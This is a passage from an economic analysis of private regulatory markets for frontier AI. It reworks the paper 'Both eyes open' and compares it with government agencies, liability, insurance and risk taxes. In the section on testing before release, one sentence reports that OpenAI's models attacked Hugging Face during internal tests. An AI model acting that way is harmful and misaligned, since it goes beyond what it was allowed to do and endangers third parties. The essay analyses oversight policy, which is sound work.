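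Close to the threshold, this difference can determine whether a firm chooses to be safe. With s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.75, a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 25 from being safe. It expects about 21 from being unsafe if it recognises the shared risk, so it switches to safety, but about 28 if it doesn't, so it stays unsafe.

A regulator also needs a higher detection rate to deter firms that ignore the shared risk. In the race with s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, if the regulator barred offenders and made them harmless, a detection rate of 0.17 would deter firms that understood the danger. It would take a rate of 0.24 to deter firms that ignored it. Convincing those firms that the danger was real would therefore partly substitute for better inspection.

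Firms may accept that one firm's disaster would harm them all and still misjudge how likely a disaster is. If the true risk is 0.8 but firms believe it is 0.6, they stay unsafe in this race, although copying one another would lead them to act safely if they knew the true risk.

The model makes it look easier than it is for firms to recognize the danger of carelessness, because its firms compare expected payoffs, which already include the average losses from disasters. Real firms see only what has happened to their competitors so far. If no disaster has occurred, careless competitors may simply look faster and more successful. If a disaster destroyed the whole industry, no firms would be left to learn from it.

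Anthropic's warning to investors about a backlash shows that it recognises one form of collective risk, but is not evidence that the company develops its models more cautiously as a result.

### A firm with little left to lose

A firm that expects to lose the race has the weakest reason to be careful. Suppose its rival is already unsafe, with s = 1.5 and a 60 percent risk of disaster. If the firm stays safe, it earns nothing and its rival earns 60 on average. If it also becomes unsafe, its average earnings rise to 12, but its rival's fall to 12 and the chance of a disaster rises to 84 percent.

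The firm may understand all of this, including that a disaster would ruin everyone, and still join in because it has no winnings to lose.

A valuable existing business can make safety the better choice for a firm. Suppose each firm in the same race also owns a business worth 80 that any disaster would destroy. A firm that stays safe then keeps 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average, while a firm that becomes unsafe averages 0.16 × (75 + 80), or about 25.

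In this race, a firm whose rival is not careful will be careful itself only if its business is worth more than 50. In the race with s = 4 and a risk of 0.5, the threshold is 200, or 300 if the rival is careful, because the firm has much more to gain by racing. The same thresholds apply when a disaster harms only the firm that causes it, because only the danger that a firm's own conduct poses to its own business restrains it.

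This suggests that a diversified company such as Alphabet has more reason to be careful than a startup whose value depends on winning. The difference is smaller if the disaster is a backlash against AI that leaves the company's other businesses intact.

A good regulator can give even the losing firm a reason to be safe. If the high-quality regulator from the main results also makes the firms it catches harmless, a safe firm with an unsafe rival can expect a payoff of 40, the same as when a disaster harms only the firm that causes it. If the safe firm becomes unsafe too, it can expect only about 22. But the regulator has to catch the rival before the rival wins the race or causes a disaster.

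## When the public bears harm that firms do not expect to pay for

Suppose that in the race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60 percent risk of disaster, a disaster would also cause public harm of 30. Firms that do not expect to pay for any of this harm make the same choices as before. A firm with a safe rival still earns 60 on average by being unsafe and 50 by being safe. But two unsafe firms, which together earn 60 on average, now also cause average public harm of 18. Society as a whole gets 42, compared with 100 if both firms are safe.

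An externality makes safe development more valuable to society without giving firms any reason to choose it. Collective risk, by contrast, reduces firms' own payoffs and makes them slightly more careful. The 2023 preprint of *Both eyes open* states that the regulatory market does not target the externality, so adding the externality does not change the market's effect on behaviour. The 2024 version drops that sentence, but the point still holds because its table of firms' payoffs leaves out the public's losses. That version also adds penalties for negligent regulators, which would change behaviour.

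*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows the same split between what a firm chooses and what is best for society, using a model of cybersecurity. In the model, a single firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. A breach harms customers, partners and infrastructure as well as the firm. With Choi's illustrative figures for financial services, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84 however much outsiders would lose. If they would lose as much as the firm, Choi's formula puts the best level for society at 0.53.

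### The published result

*Both eyes open* recalculates the change in welfare with large externalities, keeping the detection rate at 0.6 and the vigilant payment at 1.2. When the external harm equals, for example, 20 percent of the benefit to society of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, the regulatory market becomes significantly better at improving welfare. With still larger externalities, overregulation "ceases to be an important concern".

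In the opening example, two unsafe firms would gain 150 if no disaster happened, and the public's loss of 30 is 20 percent of that. Making both firms safe raises their own total by 40 and saves the public 18, so society gains 58. The regulators do nothing differently, and the improvement comes from counting the public's savings, which the earlier calculation left out.

### What "20 percent" means

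Neither version of the paper prints the payoffs behind this result, so the thresholds below are a reconstruction. Let e be the public's loss in a disaster, as a fraction of the benefit that fast development would bring if nothing went wrong. Two unsafe firms then produce (1 − p_r)sv for themselves and cost the public p_r·e·sv on average. Two safe firms produce v and harm nobody. Society prefers safety when

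**p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + e)**

For s = 1.5, harm of 20 percent lowers the threshold modestly, from 0.33 to 0.28. This result depends on how the harm is defined. It could instead be 20 percent of what safe firms produce, or of the extra benefit from speed. It could also occur whenever firms are unsafe, with or without a disaster.

| Harm to the public | Threshold if s = 1.5 | Threshold if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
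| None | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 20% of the fast benefit, only in a disaster | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 20% of the safe benefit, only in a disaster | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 20% of the extra benefit from speed, only in a disaster | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 20% of the fast benefit, whenever firms are unsafe | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The paper's phrase "as soon as possible" suggests the fast benefit but does not show whether the harm is certain, which matters more than the choice of benefit. If the harm is certain, the threshold is 1 − 1/s − e, and society wants caution in the slower race at a risk of only 13 percent.

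Some harms from AI occur without a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, which cause victims psychological and social harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to models that make cyberattacks easier. The costs of these attacks fall mainly on victims and institutions, and developers do not fully account for them when deciding who gets access. Both works support the existence of an externality but not the figure of 20 percent, because neither estimates these harms as a share of AI's benefits.

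Choi also multiplies losses by 1 + e, but defines e as a share of the firm's own loss from a breach. In the race model, measuring e against the loss or the benefit gives the same result, because an unsafe firm that has a disaster loses exactly the benefit it would have gained. In Choi's model the loss and the benefit differ, so an externality of 20 percent of the firm's loss equals about 11 percent of the benefit from AI in the retail example and about 23 percent in the healthcare example. A percentage taken from one model and used in the other could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

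The reconstruction also assumes that the public's loss depends on how much of the prize the firms lose. If either firm's disaster could do all the harm by itself, and the disasters were independent, two unsafe firms would be more likely to cause that harm than one. The threshold for s = 1.5 and e = 0.2 would then be 0.25.

### How larger harms shrink the case for speed

The firms' threshold for choosing safety stays at 0.78 for s = 1.5 and 0.92 for s = 4, so the compliance zone still covers 13 percent of the range. Every race that leaves the innovation zone therefore enters the dilemma zone. The next table assumes that the harm occurs only in a disaster and measures it against the fast benefit.

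| Harm to the public | Society's threshold, s = 1.5 | Society's threshold, s = 4 | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.75 | 60% | 27% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 50% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 40% | 47% |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 30% | 57% |
| 900% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 6% | 81% |

With harm of 20 percent, half the range is still in the innovation zone, so overregulation would still be a serious worry. The paper's claim that overregulation stops mattering holds only if harms are much larger or occur even without a disaster.

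In the running case, with s = 4 and a risk of 50 percent, firms that race unsafely produce 200 on average and safe firms produce 100. Society prefers safety only if a disaster would harm the public by more than 200, which is half the fast benefit of 400. In the original welfare example the public loses 300, so society gets 100 from safety and an average of 50 from unsafe racing. If the risk is also collective, the firms' totals are already equal, so any harm to the public makes safety better.

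### The language-model example again

*Both eyes open* expects mainly overregulation in its example of language models that spread misinformation, but it reaches this conclusion before it introduces externalities. The example's central figures are a risk of 50 percent and a speed advantage of 4. With these figures, adding harm of 20 percent would not reverse the conclusion, because the risk threshold falls only to 0.63, which is still above the 50 percent risk. Even if the harm were certain, it would have to exceed 25 percent to reverse the conclusion.

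The paper's example treats misinformation as a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained, but the next paragraph describes it as a harm that developers are unlikely to count among their own costs. If the second description is right and developers lose nothing, unsafe firms produce 400, and society prefers safety only if the public's loss exceeds 600.

That is the same total as before, when the developers lost 400 and the public had to lose another 200. Society's choice depends on the total loss. Speed gains 300, so a 50 percent chance of losing more than 600 outweighs it. Firms consider only their own losses, so developers that lose nothing in a disaster race unsafely at any level of risk and are harder for inspectors to deter. If regulators slow offenders to half the safe pace, the detection rate needed to make imitating firms act safely in this race rises from 0.83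 to 0.92.

An externality leaves firms' behaviour unchanged only when the harm to the public is in addition to the firms' own losses. If harm shifts from firms to the public, for example because a law protects developers from lawsuits, firms also become less careful.

### Larger payments and better detection

*Both eyes open* concludes that governments facing large externalities can justify paying private regulators more and can aim for higher detection rates, because the cost of overregulation is small by comparison.

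The reconstruction supports the second lesson. For regulators that slow offenders to half the safe pace, the ideal detection rate is 0.65 without an externality. With harm of 20 percent, it rises to 0.67 for s = 1.5 and 0.77 for s = 4. With harm of 100 percent, it is 0.72 for s = 1.5 and 0.86 for s = 4.

The case for larger payments alone is weaker. In the running case, the public loss is 300 and the detection rate is 0.6, which is too low to deter the firms. If a generous payment keeps good regulators at work anyway, and the firms they catch can no longer cause a disaster, inspection lowers the firms' average total from 200 to 140 and the public's average loss from 150 to 96. Society ends up with 44, compared with 50 without inspection and 100 with safe firms.

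In this race, inspection that deters nobody is worthwhile only if the public's loss exceeds about 333. Below that, extra money helps only if it buys better detection. If regulators could detect 83 percent of unsafe firms, the firms would switch to safety and society would get the full 100. But *Both eyes open* concedes that further incentives may not solve the problem when detection rates are very low, since the task may be too difficult at the time.

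In Choi's model, a regulator that can make AI safer does not have to limit its deployment as much, which is another reason to invest in better methods. In the financial-services example, a planner who controls both deployment and security spending would allow a deployment level of 0.53. A regulator who can limit only deployment would allow 0.26, because the firm still spends too little on security.

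Agreements among the firms are a poor substitute. *Both eyes open* suggests that private regulators could enforce voluntary safety agreements, and earlier work by Han and others found that such agreements could increase compliance without risking overregulation. But the paper also warns that these agreements ignore externalities. In the race with s = 1.5 and harm of 20 percent, two firms gain from a mutual promise to be safe only if the risk is above 33 percent, so an agreement would not cover races with a risk between 28 and 33 percent. In the running case, safety would halve the firms' total, so no developer would sign, even though the public stands to lose 300.

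### Penalties for negligent regulators

Large externalities may also justify penalties for private regulators whose negligence leads to a disaster. The 2024 version of *Both eyes open* tests such a penalty in its appendix, setting it at 5 alongside the usual payment of 1.2. In that test, the penalty eliminates lax regulators at all but the lowest risks.

Penalties on regulators can be much smaller than penalties on AI companies because regulators gain less from bad behaviour. In the running case, a regulator saves only 1 by being lax. Without inspection, a firm with a safe rival earns 200 on average by being unsafe and 50 by being safe, so a fine would have to cost it more than 150 on average to deter it.

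The paper does not give the payoffs for this test either, but a simple version reproduces the pattern. Suppose a lax regulator pays a penalty of 5 whenever an unsafe firm it oversees causes a disaster. At a risk of 60 percent, its expected penalty is 3. The expected penalty exceeds the saving of 1 at any risk above 20 percent, even without the vigilant payment.

Good regulators might leave as well. In the running case, firms remain unsafe under a high-quality regulator, which fails to catch 40 percent of them. Half of those have disasters. If the regulator had to pay for every disaster, the penalty would cost it 1 on average, in addition to the 1 it loses by investing in quality. The total of 2 exceeds the payment of 1.2, even if the government never took that payment back. Lax regulators would do worse still, so nobody would want the work. Since firms may not operate without a regulator,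 the government would have to stop the industry, relax the penalty or do the inspecting itself.

*Both eyes open* recognises this risk and says that high-quality regulators must be unlikely to receive large fines. They could avoid such fines by detecting most unsafe conduct, or by proving that they did everything possible and did not exaggerate their confidence. The second option depends on officials being able to tell an honest failure from a negligent one. A penalty also deters only a regulator that can pay it. If a regulator has assets of just 1, a 60 percent risk of disaster costs it 0.6 on average, which is less than it saves by being lax.

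### Whether a large enough harm justifies any rule

A sceptic could object that nobody has measured the externality, so anyone who wants a rule can assume a harm big enough to justify it. At a risk of 1 percent, society prefers safety if the public would lose about 32 times the fast benefit when s = 1.5, or 74 times when s = 4. Those multiples are very large, but someone who fears a global catastrophe may well accept them.

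The objection can be right about rules that reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose a rule slows the firms in the running case to the safe pace but lowers the risk only from 50 to 40 percent. If the public would lose 300, society gets 60 − 120 = −60 with the rule and 50 without it, so the rule does damage. But if the public would lose more than 1,400, the same rule is better than no rule, because cutting the risk of such a large loss by ten percentage points outweighs what society loses from the delay.

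Even if the potential harm to the public is catastrophic, a government still has to show that its regulation works. If the firms slow down and the risk stays at 50 percent, society loses 150 however large the harm, because the public is in the same danger with or without the rule. A rule that raises the risk, perhaps by handing the lead to less careful developers abroad, does more damage the larger the harm is.

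The existence of an externality does not show how strict a rule should be. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who account for their own exposure to an AI disaster but not for how their investment affects its probability. It proves that a sufficiently small coordinated cut from the level of AI capacity that competition produces raises human welfare. The proof covers only small cuts from that level, so it does not support a halt.

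### Benefits to the public that the model leaves out

A measure of welfare that includes the public's losses should also include its gains. Han and colleagues write that AI development should benefit both developers and "interested users in society", but they judge what society prefers by adding up only the developers' payoffs. This leaves out both victims of a disaster and patients who would live longer because of an earlier cure.

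Let b be the public's benefit from AI as a fraction of the firms' benefit. If the public keeps this benefit even after a disaster, as it might keep a published cure, society's threshold becomes

**p_r > (1 + b)(1 − 1/s) / (1 + e)**

A 20 percent benefit then exactly cancels a 20 percent harm, and for s = 1.5 the threshold rises from 0.28 back to 0.33. A 50 percent benefit raises the threshold to 0.42, so society would accept more risk than in the original model.

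If a disaster destroys the public's benefit along with the firms', the threshold is (1 − 1/s) / (1 + e/(1 + b)). A benefit of 20 percent raises this only to 0.29, and no benefit can raise it above 0.33. The difference is enough to reverse the answer in the running case. The table assumes that a disaster costs the public 300 and that the public's benefit is 25 percent of the firms'.

| Benefit to the public | Society's total if firms are safe | Society's total if firms are unsafe |
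|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Lost in a disaster | 125 | 100 |
| Survives a disaster | 125 | 150 |

The row that applies depends on the type of disaster. Patients can still benefit from a developer's medical discoveries if a scandal bankrupts the company, but not if a catastrophe kills those patients.

The last row probably also overstates the value of speed, because in it a cure that arrives four times sooner is worth four times as much. Suppose that careful developers would find a cure after 20 years and careless ones after 5. Over a century, patients would benefit for 80 years with careful developers and 95 with careless ones, a difference of only 19 percent. Applying that ratio to the public's benefit lowers society's total from unsafe firms to about 80, which makes safety the better choice again. The extra 15 years would still matter enormously to the patients who would die waiting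 for the later cure.

Research on science as a whole suggests that these benefits can outweigh a substantial risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the gains in health and income from a year of research with the danger of bringing forward a "time of perils". On the paper's scale, the return is 331 if there is no such danger and 227 if the danger is as great as specialists estimate. It falls to zero only at about 3.4 times their estimate. If the time of perils has already begun, so that a pause could no longer delay it, the return at that higher level of danger is 251. A pause would then sacrifice the benefits without preventing the harm, as would a rule that leaves the risk unchanged.

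Faster development might protect the public from other catastrophes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to human survival, including those from synthetic biology, so delaying it would leave people exposed for longer. But delay also gives researchers more time to make the AI safe. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total danger if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

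## Private regulators compared with a government agency, liability and insurance

The case for overseeing AI companies is stronger the more a disaster would hurt the public or competing developers. But a government could oversee AI companies without private regulators, by inspecting them itself, making them pay for the harm they cause, requiring them to buy insurance or taxing the risks they take. Of these alternatives, *Both eyes open* compares private regulators only with a government agency, and finds that private regulators do better. It reports this comparison for the basic model, in which a disaster hurts only the firm that causes it.

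### An agency that always inspects

The agency in this comparison detects 60 percent of unsafe firms, the same as a high-quality private regulator, and inspects equally thoroughly in every race. In the dilemma zone, where society prefers safety but competition selects speed, the agency deters every firm from acting unsafely, so the zone disappears. Private regulators do less well there because they sometimes become lax.

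Outside the dilemma zone, the agency keeps slowing down firms even though society would be better off if it left them alone. The paper reports a "massive loss in welfare" from this overregulation. Private regulators overregulate much less, because most of them stop investing where they cannot deter firms. The paper calls this a failsafe and argues that it makes private regulators the better choice when officials do not know which zone they are in.

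However, the failsafe depends on whether regulators can deter firms, not on whether society wants firms to slow down. In the basic model, a detection rate of 0.6 deters firms in about the same races in which society prefers safety. But when a disaster hurts other people, society wants more caution, and private regulators earn nothing extra for providing it.

For example, when unsafe firms are four times as fast as safe ones and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, a detection rate of 0.6 is too low to deter them. Private regulators then mostly give up, while an agency keeps slowing the firms it catches. The table uses the payoffs reconstructed earlier and assumes that a caught firm can no longer cause a disaster.

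| Losses from a disaster | Society's total without inspection | With an agency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm at fault loses | 200 | 140 | −60 |
| The public also loses 300 | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Every firm loses, but not the public | 100 | 124 | +24 |
| Every firm loses, and the public loses 300 | −125 | 16 | +141 |

In every row, society's total with private regulators is close to its total without inspection. This is an advantage in the first row, the case the paper examines, but a serious failure in the last. The agency's gains, however, depend on catching firms before they can cause a disaster. Otherwise, the agency lowers the total in the last row from −125 to about −158.

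### The break-even point

A simple calculation shows how likely the dilemma zone has to be before an agency is the better choice. Let q be the chance that a race is in the dilemma zone, G the average gain from deterring unsafe firms there, and L the average loss from overregulation elsewhere. Suppose that the agency deters all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, while private regulators deter a share m of it and never overregulate. The agency then produces qG − (1 − q)L on average and private regulators produce qmG, so the agency wins if

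**q(1 − m)G > (1 − q)L**

These figures are illustrative. If private regulators deter 70 percent of unsafe conduct, the benefit of deterrence is 50 and the harm from overregulation is 100, an agency is the better choice only if q is above 0.87. If the benefit is instead 500 and the harm is 20, the threshold falls to 0.12. An official who thinks the two zones are equally likely should therefore choose private regulators in the first case and an agency in the second.

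Losses that spread beyond the firm at fault favour the agency because they enlarge the dilemma zone, make deterrence there more valuable and reduce the loss from slowing firms down elsewhere. Suppose that every combination of risk and speed in the paper's range is equally likely and m is still 0.7. When losses are confined to one firm, the dilemma zone covers 27 percent of races, and the agency wins only if G is at least nine times L. In the reconstruction, collective risk raises the zone's share to 44 percent and lowers the required ratio of G to L to about four. If the public would instead lose as much from a disaster as fast development could earn, the share is 57 percent and the ratio is 2.5.

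The small number of frontier developers also favours an agency, because good private regulators become rarer in the dilemma zone when the model has ten firms instead of fifty. If m falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the break-even value of q in the first example drops from 0.87 to 0.80.

Systemic risk therefore strengthens the case for oversight but weakens one argument for private regulators, that they know when to hold back. Their supporters need a different argument, most obviously that private regulators would be better at inspecting.

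### Whether government inspectors would be as good

The comparison gives both sides the same detection rate, so it leaves out the main reason for proposing private regulators, which is that governments lack the skill to inspect AI. If an agency deters only a share a of unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, the condition becomes q(a − m)G > (1 − q)L. An agency that deters no more than private regulators do, and also overregulates elsewhere, cannot be the better option at any value of q.

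Even a moderate difference in inspectors' skill can determine whether regulation works. In the race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60 percent risk, inspectors need to detect about 41 percent of unsafe firms before imitating firms choose safety. An agency that detects 30 percent deters nobody and lowers the firms' total slightly, from 60 to 58. Regulators that detect 60 percent raise it to 100 while they keep up their standards. If competition between private regulators produced tests that much better than the government's, the gain would easily outweigh their occasional laxity.

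*Both eyes open* cannot show whether competition would do this, because its model leaves out how regulators compete. The argument about skill also applies to private bodies. Trout observes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, so an agency and an insurer would both struggle to assess the risk. A new private regulator would have to hire from the same small group of people, although it could probably pay them more than a ministry could.

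The European Commission is now the clearest example of direct government oversight. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, access models to evaluate them and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules had applied since 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

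These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing to provide information. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

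The limit on fines depends on a developer's sales, not on the harm it might cause. A company with sales of €20 billion can be fined at most €600 million, even if a disaster would cost the public a hundred times as much. Losing access to the European market is a more serious threat, and it applies before a disaster as well as after one.

Unlike the agency in the model, the Commission can choose which AI models to evaluate and how strictly to treat what it finds. It could therefore avoid some overregulation by concentrating on the most dangerous ones, but it needs capable staff to identify them. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain found that the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office appear inadequate. It recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

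The government would still need skilled staff if it used private regulators, because vigilant payments work only if officials find out when a regulator has missed something. *Both eyes open* therefore describes private regulators and government regulation as complements. Supervising regulators can take less skill than inspecting models, because officials can learn from past incidents. This does not work for dangers such as biological attacks, where finding a regulator's mistake in time may take almost as much skill as testing the model.

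### Liability when developers and officials disagree

Liability requires no inspectors. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on California's plans for frontier AI, argues that liability automatically rises with the risk. Liability also lets developers choose their own precautions, and they are often the best judges of which ones are worth the money.

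Shavell, whose model explains why firms with limited assets take too little care, also compared liability with safety regulation. He considered who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would manage to sue, and how much each system costs to run. For everyday harms from AI, developers know more about the risk than regulators do, which is a good reason to rely on liability. For catastrophes, it would be hard to pay victims and trace the cause, which favours regulation. Shavell thought governments would often do best to use both.

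Liability also covers harm to the public better than harm to competitors. Members of the public who suffer direct harm can sue, at least in principle. But if an accident at one developer provokes a crackdown on the whole industry, that developer's competitors are unlikely to recover their lost profits in court. Liability can therefore reduce an externality while doing little to reduce collective risk.

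American law does not make developers pay for all the direct harm either. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that developers are liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that the victims can prove would have prevented the harm. There may be no well-established precautions against a new danger.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that even if courts worked perfectly and developers could pay, liability could fail to deter a developer that underestimates the risk, because it would also underestimate what it will owe. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer 100 and that a disaster would cost the public 300. Officials put the risk at 50 percent, so they expect a net loss of 50. The developer puts it at 10 percent, so it expects a profit of 70 and releases the model, even though it knows it must compensate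 every victim in full.

In their economic model, a developer can release a product to everyone immediately or first try it on a limited group. If the developer and society agree about the risk, full liability leads to the right decisions. If the developer is more optimistic, liability fails. A tax based on the officials' estimate of the harm can stop a bad release, but it does not ensure that trials are the right size. The best size for a trial depends on the ratio R between the expected future gain from the information and the immediate net harm of exposing one more person. If only a trial of the whole population is certain to be informative, the best share of the population to include is

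**(αR)^(1/(1 − α))**

up to a maximum of 100 percent. Here α, which is less than 1, measures how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of people. With α at 0.5 and R at 0.4, the trial should include 4 percent of the population. An optimistic developer expects the trial to clear its product and so overrates the information. If it thinks R is 1, it includes 25 percent. Officials could correct the tax if they knew what the developer believed, but the developer would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

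Guerreiro and his co-authors propose that officials limit the size of the trial and then use the evidence it produces to decide whether to approve a full release. Officials do not need to know what the developer believes. The solution also works in a version of the model in which developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

This is a strong argument for testing before release, but it has two limits. In the model, a decision is correct if it fits the officials' beliefs, so blocking a useful product counts as correct even when the officials are too pessimistic. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which makes small trials fairly safe. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, when they had no users, so a regulator that only approved releases would have acted too late to prevent this.

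The argument does not settle who should run the trials. Private regulators could run them and report to officials, who would make the final decision. Guerreiro and colleagues expect liability to work well where developers know much more than officials, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. Frontier AI fits those conditions poorly because scientists disagree about catastrophic risk and the possible losses are very large.

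Governments could also make developers pay for part of one another's disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a shared liability scheme that would give each firm a reason to monitor its competitors. Firms might set up a joint insurance fund, as many of the largest American law firms have done, or agree to share safety technology. Shared liability turns harm to the public into a collective risk for the industry, but that alone does not make firms careful. Like the nuclear operators' pool, the scheme depends on firms inspecting one another, but AI developers guard their secrets closely.

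### Compulsory insurance

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would be better than private regulators that developers choose and pay, because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer that passed a dangerous model would have to pay the victims, whereas a private regulator that did so might lose its licence.

This works only if the price of insurance depends on how careful the developer is. The table uses the earlier example of five firms, in which a disaster costs each firm 10 and outsiders 150, and the firm at fault has assets worth 30. It shows how much of the total loss that firm takes into account.

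| Arrangement | Loss the firm counts | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | 30 | 15% |
| Insurance for 100, with a price that reflects the risk | 130 | 65% |
| Insurance for 150, with a price that reflects the risk | 160 | 80% |
| Insurance for 150, with a fixed price | 10 | 5% |

Accurately priced insurance largely solves the problem of firms that cannot pay, though it leaves out the competitors' losses of 40. Insurance at a fixed price is worse than no insurance, because the insurer takes over the loss without giving the firm any reason to prevent it.

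Insurers may not know enough to set accurate prices. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their customers use, for what purposes, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

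Trout (2026) is more optimistic in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s but estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout also argues that crude premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its operations would still discourage excessive risk-taking. Such premiums would slow the race, but they would not reward a developer for being more careful than a competitor of the same size.

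Correlated losses are a harder problem because insurers normally rely on claims being unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100 million loss in a given year. If the losses are unrelated, reserves of $400 million will cover all the claims in 99.7 percent of years. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of facing $10 billion in claims that year, and the same reserves would cover only 4 percent of them.

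A single catastrophe at one developer could also be too large to insure. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer frontier developers a few hundred million dollars of cover, priced at 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Cover of $300 million would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, although the insurance industry could in principle carry far more.

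He therefore recommends that governments require a few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the most dangerous cases, such as biological weapons, and developers could not use an insurance company they own. To make this cover available, he would encourage developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force commercial insurers to provide the cover jointly.

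Even $2 billion is only 2 percent of a $100 billion disaster. Trout concedes that spreading risk across customers works poorly for catastrophes. He thinks the main benefit of insurance is that an insurer with a lot to lose will study the danger, monitor developers and insist on safeguards, as a private regulator would.

Trout's insurer would almost certainly be a monopoly, while Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete. Trout points to evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses, since no competitor can copy their research and undercut their prices. Copying could also discourage the invention that a regulatory market is supposed to produce. If every private regulator could adopt a competitor's new test for free, each would have less reason to develop one. Patents or secrecy might protect the inventor, but then the best test would not be available to everyone.

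An insurer may also find it cheaper to fight victims' claims than to prevent harm. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He recommends requiring developers to disclose more and making them liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, which would leave less to dispute in court.

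Compulsory insurance could create a new collective risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited or withdrew their cover against terrorism, and major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped until the government intervened. If developers could not legally operate without insurance, a disaster at one might lead insurers to withdraw cover from all the others, forcing them to shut down.

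Catastrophe bonds would reduce this danger by raising the money in advance. The developer pays investors regular interest, and a separate legal entity holds the investors' capital as security in case a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could require frontier developers to maintain a minimum level of this cover as a condition of their licence. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but only up to the value of the bonds. Investors who hold small shares of many bonds would also have less reason than a specialised insurer to inspect the developer.

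### Taxes on risk

A tax could make a developer take account of losses that neither courts nor insurers would charge to it, including losses to competitors. In the five-firm example, a disaster caused by one firm costs everyone else 190. The right tax is 190 multiplied by the probability that the firm causes a disaster. A developer with a 1 percent risk would pay 1.9, and one with a 5 percent risk would pay 9.5. Both would pay before anything went wrong, so the tax would also affect a company that could never afford to compensate its victims.

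Trout (2024) proposes something similar, a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on how much effective computing power the developer uses, and would fund a government disaster insurance programme.

Computing power is much easier to measure than risk, but only a rough substitute for it. If the two developers in the example trained models of the same size, they would pay the same fee despite the fivefold difference in risk. The fee would discourage large training runs without encouraging developers to make each run safer. Trout himself criticises the American oil spill fund for doing nothing to encourage care. That fund raises most of its money through a fixed tax on each barrel. He considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

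A fee that rewarded care would need inspectors to estimate each model's risk. The government would still have to choose between employing inspectors itself and licensing private ones.

### Hadfield's reply

Hadfield does not see private regulators as a substitute for the state. She and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argue that only governments can set binding minimum standards, decide who is liable for harm, and license private inspectors or revoke their licences. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, they say that insurance alone would not work because insurers cannot price AI risks until the law makes clear who has to pay. They also think government agencies cannot keep pace with companies that develop new systems in weeks or months.

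One version of private regulators, called independent verification organisations, would work alongside liability and insurance. Insurers could offer discounts to developers that had passed inspection, and public bodies could refuse to buy from those that had not. Countries without the expertise to regulate AI could accept inspections by organisations that trusted governments had licensed. A bill in Ohio would require courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to such an inspection, although victims could still present evidence that the developer had been careless.

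This reply is convincing about the need to combine instruments, but combining them can also weaken them. If a developer gets legal protection after a poor inspection, it expects to pay less for any harm it causes, so the externality grows. The protection makes sense only if inspectors find dangers that the threat of lawsuits would not have led the developer to fix.

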